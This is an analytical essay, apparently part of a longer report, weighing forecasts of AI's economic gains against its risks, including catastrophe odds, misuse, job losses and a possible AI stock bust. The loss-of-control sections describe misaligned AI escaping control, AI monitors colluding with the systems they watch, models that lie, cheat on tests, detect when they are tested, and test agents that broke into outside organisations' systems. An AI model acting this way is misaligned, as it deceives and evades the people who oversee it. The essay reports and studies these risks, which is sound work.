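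The basic formula also leaves out new products and faster research, because it starts from the work that people do today. If AI could automate research as well as production, new ideas could make AI better, and better AI could produce more ideas. Some economic models predict that growth would then be far above anything in the past. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts for AI's addition to yearly growth over a decade ranging from 0.1 to 30 percent.

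Estimates based only on the tasks AI can do may also be too high, because of what economists call Baumol's cost disease. If AI makes software very cheap but can't do much for nursing or building, people will spend a larger share of their money on nursing and building. The sectors that AI helps least then limit how fast the whole economy can grow. For a future in which AI remains a useful tool, the OECD's range seems more realistic than Acemoglu's figure, since AI can do much more now than it could in 2024. For the rapid scenario, a formula that ignores faster research probably gives too low an estimate.

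### Benefits measured so far

The clearest recent measurements come from software, where Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a rise of up to 180 percent in coding activity but only 30 percent in releases. These figures would be consistent if writing code had been about 36 percent of the work of releasing software, AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, and everything else took as long as before. This is only a rough check, since more coding activity doesn't always mean faster work. It is more worrying that downloads didn't show a matching rise, because unused software adds little to welfare.

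The benefits are hard to find in economy-wide statistics. Total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1 percent a year over the five years to 2025. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues expects 1.2 percent in the late 2020s and 1.5 percent in the late 2040s. Information technology added perhaps 0.65 points a year in the late 1990s, so the economists expect AI's boost to be roughly half as large by 2030 and about as large by 2050.

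Many economists expect results sooner. In the World Economic Forum's September 2026 survey of chief economists, 69 percent expected AI to produce meaningful productivity gains within 12 months, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026). The respondents also expected gains in farming, mining and construction earlier than they had before, though AI has had little measured effect in those sectors so far. The 12-month prediction is useful because it can be checked in late 2027. For now, the measured evidence supports a moderate benefit from AI in some kinds of work, but doesn't show whether the benefit to the whole economy will be large.

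### Who receives the gains

LEAP's forecasts suggest that rich countries would gain more than poor ones, but the size of the difference depends on the baseline. Under rapid progress, growth in emerging and developing economies would be close to its rate in the 2000s. Compared with 2025, it would be about 1.6 percentage points higher, while growth in advanced economies would be about 3 points higher.

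Some panelists thought AI could close the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity jobs, such as farming, into more productive ones, such as factory work. Automation might also bring manufacturing back to rich countries. 林's *英媒調查：AI未來十年推動全球經濟增長 料不會引發大規模失業* reports similar worries from an October 2026 Financial Times survey of 94 economists. Countries at risk include the Philippines, Indonesia and Mexico, whose growth relies on cheap labour or outsourced services that AI could replace. One economist warned of a "compounding gap", in which early adopters keep extending their lead.

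Búsqueda reports that 54 percent of the economists in that survey were more hopeful, expecting many or almost all of the G20 countries, a group of large economies, to see significant gains from AI over the next decade. Countries that don't develop the best AI themselves can still benefit by using other countries' systems, buying cheaper goods made with AI's help and learning from others' discoveries, much as they did with electricity and computers. This seems plausible for most of the G20, but many of the poorest countries aren't members, and those with unreliable electricity or few skilled workers will find it harder to benefit.

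Within countries, the gains may go mostly to people who are already rich. The wealthiest 10 percent of American households held 71.2 percent of the country's wealth in 2023. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expects this share to reach about 73 percent by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 80 percent if it is rapid. If total wealth grows in line with the economy in the earlier example, it would rise from 100 units to 164 under slow progress or 236 under rapid progress.

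| Group | Wealth now | After 25 years, slow progress | After 25 years, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% of households | 71 | 120 | 189 |
| Other 90% of households | 29 | 44 | 47 |

The richest tenth and everyone else both end up wealthier than they are today, whether progress is slow or rapid. But rapid progress makes the richest tenth 58 percent wealthier than slow progress does, and everyone else only 7 percent wealthier. Wealth differs from income, and governments could tax the gains and share them more widely, so the difference in living standards could be much smaller. Still, for most households the choice between slow and rapid AI may matter far less than the growth figures alone would imply.

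Health gains may be uneven too. Almost all LEAP panelists expected American life expectancy to rise between 2050 and 2100, but many thought richer people would gain more. Optimists replied that AI would help combat the leading causes of death in ways that most Americans could afford.

### Whether flat life satisfaction matters

The gains in health and income don't seem to make people much more satisfied with their lives. No group's median forecast for average life satisfaction is above 6.1 out of 10 in any scenario. Someone who thinks satisfaction is what ultimately matters could conclude that AI's benefits are mostly an illusion, because people would be richer and live longer without feeling that their lives had improved.

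There are good reasons to doubt this conclusion. Panelists who expected little change often noted that the 2008 financial crisis, the Covid-19 pandemic and recent inflation had hardly affected the worldwide average, yet few people would say those events did no harm. If a pandemic barely changes the measure, a large benefit may not change it either, perhaps because people get used to new conditions or judge their lives by comparison with others.

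Average satisfaction also leaves out the value of a longer life. A person who lives to 95 instead of 85, equally satisfied throughout, has about 12 percent more life to enjoy, but the average satisfaction of the people alive at any one time might not change. For the same reason, preventing a million deaths a year could leave the worldwide average unchanged.

Other panelists expected satisfaction to stay flat or fall because they thought the wealth from AI would not reach most people, or that many would lose their sense of purpose. The worry that AI will weaken people's relationships also supports this expectation. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that this worry is about as common among the public as among the experts, compared with 50.9 percent of superforecasters. If satisfaction stays flat because of harms like these, the average would hide losses that cancel out gains.

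On either explanation, the outcome can still be better on balance if life satisfaction stays flat, as long as health and income also count and the losses elsewhere aren't too large. Flat satisfaction is a stronger objection to calling the outcome extremely good, because that term implies rapid growth in human flourishing. A world where people live to 95 and are much richer, but rate their lives at 5.6 instead of 5.4, would hardly show such growth.

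## Harms expected under slow and rapid progress

The LEAP experts who expect AI to lengthen lives and raise incomes also expect it to do damage. In the panel's ninth wave (19 May to 10 June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about global catastrophes, smaller disasters, cybercrime and democracies turning authoritarian. The table gives the experts' median answers. Most of the forecasts that assume no particular rate of AI progress come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Dashes mark figures missing from the institute's summaries.

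| Forecast | Slow progress | No assumption about AI | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | – | 10% | 15% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | – | 67% |
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | – | 62% | – |
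| Two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies turn authoritarian by 2040 | – | – | About 25% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | – | $70 billion |

The summaries have no figures for moderate progress. The forecasts that make no assumption about AI are a fair substitute, because forecasters tend to think moderate progress is the most likely of the three scenarios.

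An AI-related catastrophe is about twelve times as likely by 2030 under rapid progress as under slow progress, and five times as likely by 2050 and by 2100. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists both attributed this to governments and everyone else having less time to adapt. They disagreed about how severe the harm would be, and some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

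"Slow" here describes progress up to 2030, and AI could still speed up afterwards. Nearly all of the 2 percent risk in the slow column falls after 2030, so the estimate partly reflects risk from stronger AI that arrives late. Someone who expects AI to disappoint permanently should probably estimate less than 2 percent.

If AI accounts for 30 percent of the any-cause risk under slow progress, and the AI part is 2 percent, the any-cause risk is about 7 percent. Subtracting the AI part leaves about 5 percent for other causes, and the same subtraction gives 5 percent in the other two columns. Subtracting medians is only approximate, but the result suggests that the experts expect better AI to add a new risk without doing much to protect humanity from existing ones, such as wars and natural pandemics.

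Superforecasters are less worried. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives their medians without any assumption about AI as 0.1 percent by 2030, 0.88 percent by 2050 and 2.4 percent by 2100. AI systems give higher probabilities when asked to make the same kind of forecast. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute took the median answer of four leading models and got 0.47, 6 and 12.3 percent for the same dates. The four models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, a fivefold spread as large as the gap between the experts' forecasts for slow and rapid progress. The institute argues that the models' forecasts deserve attention because one AI model had matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark by July. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubt about people's forecasting records also applies to that model's record.

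### Smaller disasters

An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion is far more likely than a global catastrophe. The median superforecaster put the chance of such a smaller event by 2050 at 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for experts and 35 percent for the public. Superforecasters therefore do expect AI to cause disasters, but ones that kill far less than a tenth of humanity.

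Both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 25 percent chance it happens by 2031 and a 50 percent chance it happens by 2035. For the median expert, this implies an overall probability of roughly 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035.

A yes to this question would be weak evidence about whether AI is good on balance, since one airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. The median LEAP expert also expects that rapid progress would prevent over a million more deaths a year from three diseases by 2050 than slow progress would. The forecast matters more for what might follow a disaster, which could be sensible rules or panic.

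Of the harms considered here, cybercrime has the best continuing data. Americans reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert expects losses to more than double again by 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to be 52 percent higher than that if it is rapid. About half of the increase expected under rapid progress would therefore also happen under slow progress. Many panelists blamed deception, such as faked video and personalised messages sent automatically to large numbers of people. Cybercrime on this scale would hurt many people, but the extra $24 billion a year in losses under rapid progress is tiny compared with the $11 trillion that, on the economists' forecasts, rapid progress would add to yearly American output by 2050.

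The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were much gloomier than the LEAP panel. According to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*, they estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 21.5 percent from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21 percent from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18 percent from concentration of power and 16.6 percent from reckless competition. LEAP's experts gave about 16 percent to all AI-driven events together by 2031, even though LEAP's threshold for deaths is far lower and its threshold for damage is the same.

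Some of the difference may come from definitions, since the 272 experts could also count severe damage to democracy or civil rights. Some probably comes from who took part, as in the February survey of safety leaders. The participants specialise in assessing AI risk, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

The same release warns against adding the percentages together because the categories overlap. For example, a cyberattack by a system with dangerous capabilities would count under two of them. The release also reports that cost-effective safeguards would reduce the number of risks above 10 percent from 18 to 5.

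### Misuse

Barak helped devise the five worlds and works at Harvard and OpenAI. His *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026) covers the ways AI could turn out badly, starting with people who deliberately use it to do harm.

Software is insecure partly because companies earn money from new features and little from fixing bugs, while others often bear the cost of an attack. Hospitals and town halls also can't afford staff to install every update and monitor their networks all night. AI helps attackers find weaknesses, but it also makes fixes cheap and could give a small charity its own round-the-clock security team. Barak expects defenders to gain more eventually, though he allows that attackers may adopt AI sooner. The LEAP forecasts are consistent with that delay. Panelists who predicted heavy losses thought that old systems and human error would still favour attackers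 in 2031, but we can't infer from this who will have the advantage in 2045.

Biological weapons worry Barak more. For most weapons of mass destruction, an attacker has to get rare materials and build the weapon without being noticed. The materials and equipment for biological weapons may be within reach of many more people, so lack of knowledge does more to stop them. An AI system that supplied the knowledge would remove that protection. Developers can train their models to refuse, but freely downloadable models keep improving, so Barak sees refusals as a way to delay the threat. He would use that time for early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Early detection and faster vaccines would also help against natural pandemics, so they would be worth having even if AI falls short of expectations.

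States can misuse AI too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes how AI could speed up weapons development and make governments think that whoever falls behind will lose everything. Automated systems could also misjudge an attack or weaken nuclear deterrence, causing a crisis to escalate without anyone intending it. Insider.gr reports that LEAP forecasters named engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as routes to mass death. One of the less worried forecasters wrote that the most plausible routes probably ran through human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. If so, much of the danger depends on relations between governments, and weaker AI would only partly reduce it.

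### Accidents in critical systems

LEAP panelists most often expected a major harm event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such errors can be unintentional. For example, an operator might let an AI system run part of a power grid or a payment network, and people might stop checking it because it usually works. If many operators rely on the same model, the same mistake can happen in all their systems on the same day.

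David Krueger, who runs a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate life-or-death decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. Competition also discourages caution, because a company that slows down to test its product alone bears the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit.

Accidents depend on how much people trust AI as well as on how capable it is. A mediocre system that runs a hospital's drug orders can do more harm than a highly capable one that isn't connected to anything. Slow technical progress therefore offers less protection against accidents than against engineered pandemics. If people eagerly adopt unreliable systems, accidents could be fairly common even if AI falls short of expectations.

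### Loss of control

The most disputed harm is that AI systems take control from people. The argument begins with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Yudkowsky and Soares claim, according to International Business Times's summary of their book, that nothing stops AI from going far beyond human ability, and that the goals developers train into a system won't remain the ones that matter once it can rewrite itself. Engineers also can't inspect the system's plans, because they train a neural network rather than design its parts. A system far more capable than people, with its own goals and plans nobody can read, would have a reason to remove human control and the means to do it.

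*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) quantifies a similar view. The catastrophe it considers is an irreversible loss of human control, and the danger rises with capability because a more capable model is more likely to pursue unintended goals and better at escaping. It takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe during a full-speed "takeoff", the period in which AI races past human ability, from the AI Futures Project. The paper expresses this as a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ. For a probability of 75 percent, H is about 1.386. If the takeoff lasts 18 months, as in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the average hazard is 1.386 ÷ 18, or 0.077 a month, which means a chance of about 7 percent every month.

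The 75 percent falls to about 40 percent if independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes these figures as judgments in a worked example, and repeats its calculations with 25 percent. The figures don't contradict LEAP's 10 percent for rapid progress, because the AI Futures Project's example assumes a takeoff that LEAP's rapid scenario doesn't require, and it counts a loss of control even if it kills nobody.

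Part of the risk comes from keeping a dangerous model in use, since each month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. If that is right, AI that stops improving is safe only if it stops before it becomes dangerous. If it stopped just above that level, the risk would continue each month until someone withdrew the model or learned to control it.

Barak takes the danger seriously but thinks it less likely. In the story Yudkowsky and Soares tell in their book, one system escapes and engineers a virus to make humanity dependent on it. Barak finds a gradual version more realistic, in which each generation of AI helps to build a slightly less trustworthy successor. Current models lie, cheat on tests and ignore instructions, but he argues that this is "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures stay related to the task. A model asked to do X may do a narrow or overeager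 version of X, but it doesn't generally pretend to do X while secretly working on an unrelated goal of its own.

The distinction determines whether AI can supervise AI. If each of three monitors misses a fifth of harmful actions and they fail independently, only 0.8 percent get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the monitors secretly share a goal with the system they are watching, every harmful action gets past, and adding monitors doesn't help. Barak admits that such scheming could emerge as models improve, and that it will become harder to test for because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. He also expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI helps build its successors, and thinks developers can make it shrink if they invest enough.

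In the summer of 2026, AI agents in tests at OpenAI and other companies broke into outside organisations' systems, in one case with hundreds of agents coordinating. The news spread fears of an AI catastrophe to a much wider public. The break-ins give some support to both sides. The Los Angeles Times describes agents that hacked another company to solve a problem, which looks like the overeager pursuit of a task that Barak describes. But his solution, monitoring by AI, works only if AI systems don't join forces, so agents that coordinate this readily make it less likely to work. LEAP's ninth wave closed before any company disclosed these incidents, and its figures might be higher today. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development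 of the most advanced AI.

Sceptics doubt that AI could take over quickly, if at all. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists 143 lines of reasoning in the debate on existential risk. The sceptical ones include the claims that progress is narrow and gradual, that people will add safety controls as they build each version, and that physical and network limits would stop an AI system from spreading rapidly around the world. Some sceptics also argue that self-improvement gets harder at every step, so no runaway process would start.

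The claim that AI progress is narrow is much less convincing now, given what AI has since done in mathematics and software. The argument about physical limits is better, since factories, power stations and laboratories still take time to build, however capable the planner is. This is strong evidence against a takeover in days, but much weaker evidence against a gradual one, in which people hand over control because AI does the work more cheaply.

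### Concentration of power

A small group of people could also use AI to take control. Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people leak documents, resign or refuse. AI systems that replaced them might do none of these things. Barak adds that surveillance laws don't anticipate what AI can do, and that courts and legislatures have adopted AI more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check. Anyone with exclusive access to the best models would have a further advantage.

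Some developers hope to train AI to refuse to take part in a power grab. Barak thinks this will fail, partly because a model inside a classified system has too little information about the outside world to determine what it is helping with. He also doesn't want AI to decide when to disobey an elected government. He would give powerful AI to courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens, so that the people who oversee a government can keep up with it.

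The LEAP forecasts point in the same direction, though less dramatically. The Economist Intelligence Unit classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expects the number to stay at about two through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert sees a 25 percent chance of at least four and a 5 percent chance of at least five. Panelists who gave high numbers cited better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. The summary has no forecast for slow progress, so the 25 percent can't be compared directly with the chance under weaker AI.

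Measures against misuse and loss of control can make this danger worse. Restricting the best models to governments and a few trusted companies keeps them from terrorists, but it also gives the governments and companies that have them an enormous advantage. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes "mission creep", in which a state introduces surveillance to stop dangerous uses of AI and then uses it for other purposes. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but objects to using them as cover for entrenching American AI companies. The median LEAP expert sees a 50 percent chance that, by 2030, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

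### What a death count misses

LEAP's threshold for a global catastrophe excludes a war that killed 500 million people, a permanent dictatorship, and a world in which AI systems made every important decision and people could never take back control.

Many philosophers consider this last case among the worst possible outcomes. The Oxford philosopher Bales uses the usual definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Quick polls on AGI doom* notes that many longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future, would call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rose rapidly under it. People would be healthy and rich but would have permanently lost the ability to choose what their civilisation becomes. Barak agrees that a future controlled by AI or an unelected few wouldn't be good, however well off people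 were.

Even people who put no value on self-government have a reason to count permanent loss of control mostly as a harm. If AI governed kindly and people lived longer, happier lives, the future would be better in income, health and satisfaction and worse only in freedom, so someone who cares only about welfare could reasonably consider it a good outcome. But nobody could count on the kindness lasting, because people would have no way to correct the AI if it changed.

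Other measures include such outcomes. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* puts a global collapse of democracy or authoritarian lock-in at the top level of its severity scale for AI risks, alongside more than a million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks its AI forecasters about human disempowerment separately from catastrophe. Using LEAP's 2 or 10 percent as the whole chance of disaster leaves out permanent loss of control without mass death, which needs a separate estimate. That estimate could be larger than LEAP's figure, particularly for someone who finds the gradual route the most believable.

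### Jobs

Job losses are the harm people can already look for in the data. Stanford's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Researchers studying unemployment among graduates as a whole have found no spike.

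These findings are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of young graduates would normally go into the most exposed jobs, and employers cut those jobs by 19 percent. About 2 percent of young graduates would then need other work. If half of them found it, graduate unemployment would rise by only about one percentage point, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy could hide. The gap could still be serious for the workers affected, and for professions that train their senior staff by hiring juniors. It also doesn't prove AI is the cause, since companies may have cut junior hiring in the same fields for other reasons.

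The economists surveyed by the Financial Times in October 2026 generally didn't expect mass unemployment. But according to Qazinform, the experts on AI risk saw an 11 percent chance that inequality and unemployment would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, even with sensible safeguards. The employment data so far fit the economists' forecast better.

Barak thinks a democracy wouldn't tolerate widespread economic pain for long, and that any huge economic effect of AI would come with enough growth to pay for a better safety net. This is convincing if progress is rapid, but less so if AI can do junior office work while adding little to total output, because workers would lose jobs without the new wealth that could compensate them. Unemployment is therefore one of the few harms that might be harder to deal with if AI partly falls short of expectations.

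### Many moderate harms at once

Barak guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, no single cause will be to blame. He calls this the "hot mess" and compares it to the start of the First World War, which no government intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his example, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it. Companies build fewer data centres, computing power becomes scarce, and only the richest customers get the best models. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the American government panics and keeps new models from the public. The best AI keeps improving out of public view, in company laboratories and the military. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first.

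No step in this story requires AI to become hostile, and several could happen even while AI was disappointing its investors. The later steps depend on AI giving one country a decisive military advantage, so a lasting stall in AI progress would probably prevent them. Barak thinks it more likely than not that the years from 2030 will be very good for humanity. His list of dangers is consistent with that, because it describes how things would go wrong if they did. The "hot mess" is hard to test as a forecast, since almost any bad future would fit it, but it is a fair warning that estimating each harm separately may miss what happens when several occur together.

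## How good the outcome could be if AI underdelivers

In AI-Fizzle, Aaronson and Barak expected AI's good and bad effects to be limited. If they are right, disappointing AI leaves the world close to where it would have been anyway. LEAP's forecasts support this only partly, because slow progress seems to reduce the worst dangers much more than the everyday ones. The chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 is four fifths lower with slow progress than with rapid progress, but the expected rise in reported cybercrime losses is still about half as large.

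The claim also covers only the effects of AI itself. It leaves out what people have already done because they expected more from AI, such as borrowing to build data centres or laying off staff. Those decisions have consequences even if AI has no further effect.

### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq, an American stock index made up mostly of technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell for most of the next two months. On 30 October it dropped more than 3.5 percent as investors worried about the cost of AI, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). A week later, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the index had entered a correction, a fall of at least 10 percent from its peak. Voters in the American midterm elections had just backed limits on data centres.

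The worst week came later in November. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering ever. The next day the Nasdaq lost more than 5 percent, according to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca pretresa borze*, and it finished the week down 10 percent. By 25 November an index of chip makers was more than 43 percent below its June record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

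The wider market did better. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell more than 11 percent below its record at one point, but the Los Angeles Times' *Much of Wall Street rises* (2026) put it only 5.3 percent below the record on 2 December. AI shares were falling again two days later, partly because of a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the quarter. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was down 7.6 percent that afternoon, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026).

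None of this shows that AI stopped improving or that customers stopped wanting it. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, attributes the fall to how companies pay for AI, at a time when interest rates are high and most of the big cloud providers spend more cash than they bring in. He argues that investors' losses don't necessarily harm AI itself.

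Just before the fall began, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo had noticed a mismatch between the forecasts for AI suppliers and those for their customers. Delo reports that Slok expected the suppliers' yearly cash flow to double between 2025 and 2028, to about $2.4 trillion, while analysts who follow the customers expected much slower growth. Either the customers will earn far more than their analysts think, or the forecasts for the suppliers are too high. If the suppliers' forecasts are too high, investors would be disappointed, but the outcome for everyone else could depend on the reason. AI might add little to what its customers produce, or it might add a lot but sell at prices too low to make its suppliers rich.

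The economist Jared Bernstein leans toward calling the boom a bubble. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a conversation recorded on 12 November, he said that the industry had spent over $1 trillion since 2024 and planned to spend about $6 trillion through 2030. Its revenue so far was a little under $300 billion, and he thought it would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify the plans. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Bernstein said the chips wear out after five or six years. If all the equipment lasted that long, replacing $6 trillion of it would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. A 10 percent return for investors would add $0.6 trillion, bringing the total to about $1.7 trillion a year before electricity and staff.

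Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, raised a doubt in the same conversation by pointing out that a small chance of an enormous success can justify a high price. If a share has a 90 percent chance of becoming worthless and a 10 percent chance of rising to 12 times its price, its expected value is 1.2 times its price. Investors in AI could therefore have paid a sensible price and still be likely to lose money. Investors' losses are therefore weak evidence that AI has done badly by the standards of anyone who wasn't betting on an enormous success.

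### Whether a bust would bring a recession

In November the economist Paul Krugman argued that a burst AI bubble "will almost surely cause a recession". He was unsure how deep it would be but expected it to be worse than the slump after the 1990s technology boom. Based on the history and theory of burst bubbles, he was more confident that recovery would be slow, with high unemployment for several years.

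Another of Krugman's pieces that autumn, *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, estimates the possible losses. At the end of September, the total value of American shares was far higher relative to GDP than usual. If the ratio returned to its 2019 level, the loss would be about 80 percent of GDP, or $25 trillion. Krugman also noted that the dot-com crash came in two stages, separated by a calm period, so a pause in falling prices would not prove that the crash was over. He was less sure of this bubble than he had been of the housing bubble 20 years earlier.

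Other economists expect a milder outcome. Sofokleous10's *What if the AI bubble bursts?* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, reports that Furman thinks even a 30 percent fall in share prices and a complete halt to data centre construction would not necessarily cause an American recession. The main reason is that the United States imports most of the equipment, so if it stopped buying chips from Taiwan and South Korea, much of the lost production would be in those countries. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options* reports that Furman put the imported share of data centre investment at about 75 percent and the boom's contribution to American growth at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

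Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard also expects a mild downturn, though he thinks a bust could destroy $20 trillion of wealth. Neil Shearing of Capital Economics estimates that the fall in investment would take 0.3 percentage points off growth. Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) reports both views.

These views differ less than they seem to. Furman and Krugman agreed that the main danger to the United States is that people who have lost money on shares will spend less. Suppose Americans bear the whole $20 trillion loss and cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for every dollar they lose, a figure within the usual range of estimates. Spending would fall by $600 billion, or about 1.9 percent of GDP. Adding Furman's 0.6 or 0.7 points for lost investment brings the total to about 2.5 points, roughly a normal year's growth. A bust of that size would therefore leave the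 American economy close to recession, and fairly small changes in these assumptions would determine whether the estimate shows one.

Some of those assumptions favour the optimists. Foreigners own some of the shares, and Mint cites an estimate that households take about five quarters to adjust their spending fully. Others favour Krugman. Shares make up about 35 percent of American households' net wealth, up from 26 percent at the height of the dot-com boom. The highest-income 40 percent of households have accounted for 70 percent of consumer spending this year, according to 24 Chasa's *Как кризата в Nvidia разклати Уолстрийт и заплаши да повлече световната икономика* (2026). A heavily indebted government and a central bank worried about inflation would also have less room to help.

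Debt could turn a mild downturn into a severe one. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimates that a collapse now would cause about $50 billion in losses on data-centre loans, which the financial system could absorb. If borrowing keeps growing as expected and the collapse comes in about two years instead, the losses could reach $2 trillion. Much of the new lending goes through joint ventures and private credit funds, so it is hard to know who would bear the losses, according to Sky News Arabia's *ماذا لو انفجرت فقاعة الذكاء الاصطناعي في أميركا؟*.

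If those estimates are roughly right, an early disappointment would do less damage than a late one. The National Memo's *The AI Bubble Is Now Deflating Fast* makes this argument but acknowledges that people with pensions and retirement savings lose either way. A recession seems somewhat more likely than not if AI shares lose as much value as Perkins describes, but "almost surely" looks too strong. The losses up to early December were much smaller.

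### What remains after a crash

Investors have lost fortunes on useful technology before. British railway shares lost more than half their value in the years after their 1845 peak, but the companies had built thousands of miles of line, and trains still run on much of it. The Nasdaq fell by nearly 80 percent after the dot-com boom. Telecoms companies that had laid far too much fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and the cable later carried cheap internet traffic for others.

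The comparison is weaker for AI because its most expensive equipment doesn't last as long. A railway can run for a century, while Bernstein estimates that AI chips last five or six years. A company that bought a bankrupt rival's data centre in 2028 would get the building and power supply cheaply, but it would soon have to buy new chips.

The models themselves last longer, because anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it and the file doesn't wear out. Furman compares newer models to cars whose top speed rises from 200 to 1,000 miles an hour, which matters to racing drivers but hardly matters to most people. If he is right that older models are good enough for most purposes, much of AI's everyday value would survive a crash, as long as someone can still run the models at a reasonable price.

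Competition among AI companies could give customers most of the value that investors had hoped to collect. In Wolfers and Vanek Smith's *Anthropic's IPO, Tech Outages, and Are We In A Bubble*, the economist Justin Wolfers explains that rival companies could make AI extremely useful and cheap while earning very little from it.

The damage from a recession would also have a long time to fade before 2050. Suppose a bust permanently lowers output by 2 percent. If AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, the bottom of the OECD's range, output after 24 years is about 10 percent higher, which easily outweighs the loss. If AI adds only 0.07 points, as Acemoglu estimated, the gain is about 1.7 percent, slightly less than the loss. A bust is therefore much more likely to make the balance negative if AI also does little for productivity.

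### So-so automation

Weak AI may harm workers as much as strong AI, or more. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain why in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose work, which economists call the displacement effect. The task also becomes cheaper, and businesses and customers can spend the savings on other things that people make or do. This productivity effect creates demand for labour elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough to replace workers but saves very little money, and so creates little new demand for labour.

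Suppose a company pays workers £100 to answer customers' complaints. If a machine does it for £95, the workers lose £100 in wages and the company saves only £5. If the machine costs £20, the workers lose the same £100, but the saving is £80, which can be spent elsewhere, partly on new jobs. The example is too simple, because displaced workers usually find other work and part of the machine's cost pays the people who build it. But it shows that an excellent machine can be better for workers as a group than a mediocre one. Self-service checkouts are a familiar example of a mediocre machine, since customers do much of the work.

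AI could follow this pattern if companies use it widely for junior office work and produce little more than before. The gap in young people's employment in the most exposed jobs and the unchanged share of large companies that see any effect on profit are consistent with this. The pattern might also be temporary. Companies often need years to reorganise work around a new technology, and a system that saves 5 percent today could save 50 percent once its price falls.

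A recession would make so-so automation worse. Furman said it "terrifies" him that companies might use one to make AI-related layoffs permanent by not rehiring when business recovers. American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. One weak month in a period of high interest rates is very little evidence about AI, but it makes the recession Furman worries about less hypothetical.

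### Harms that need no better AI

A criminal can already use AI to send a million personalised scam messages, and a government doesn't need a breakthrough to search years of camera footage or read every citizen's messages. The main limit in both cases is cost, which would probably keep falling for years after capabilities stalled. Criminals and secret police would then find new uses for AI as it got cheaper, as would everyone else.

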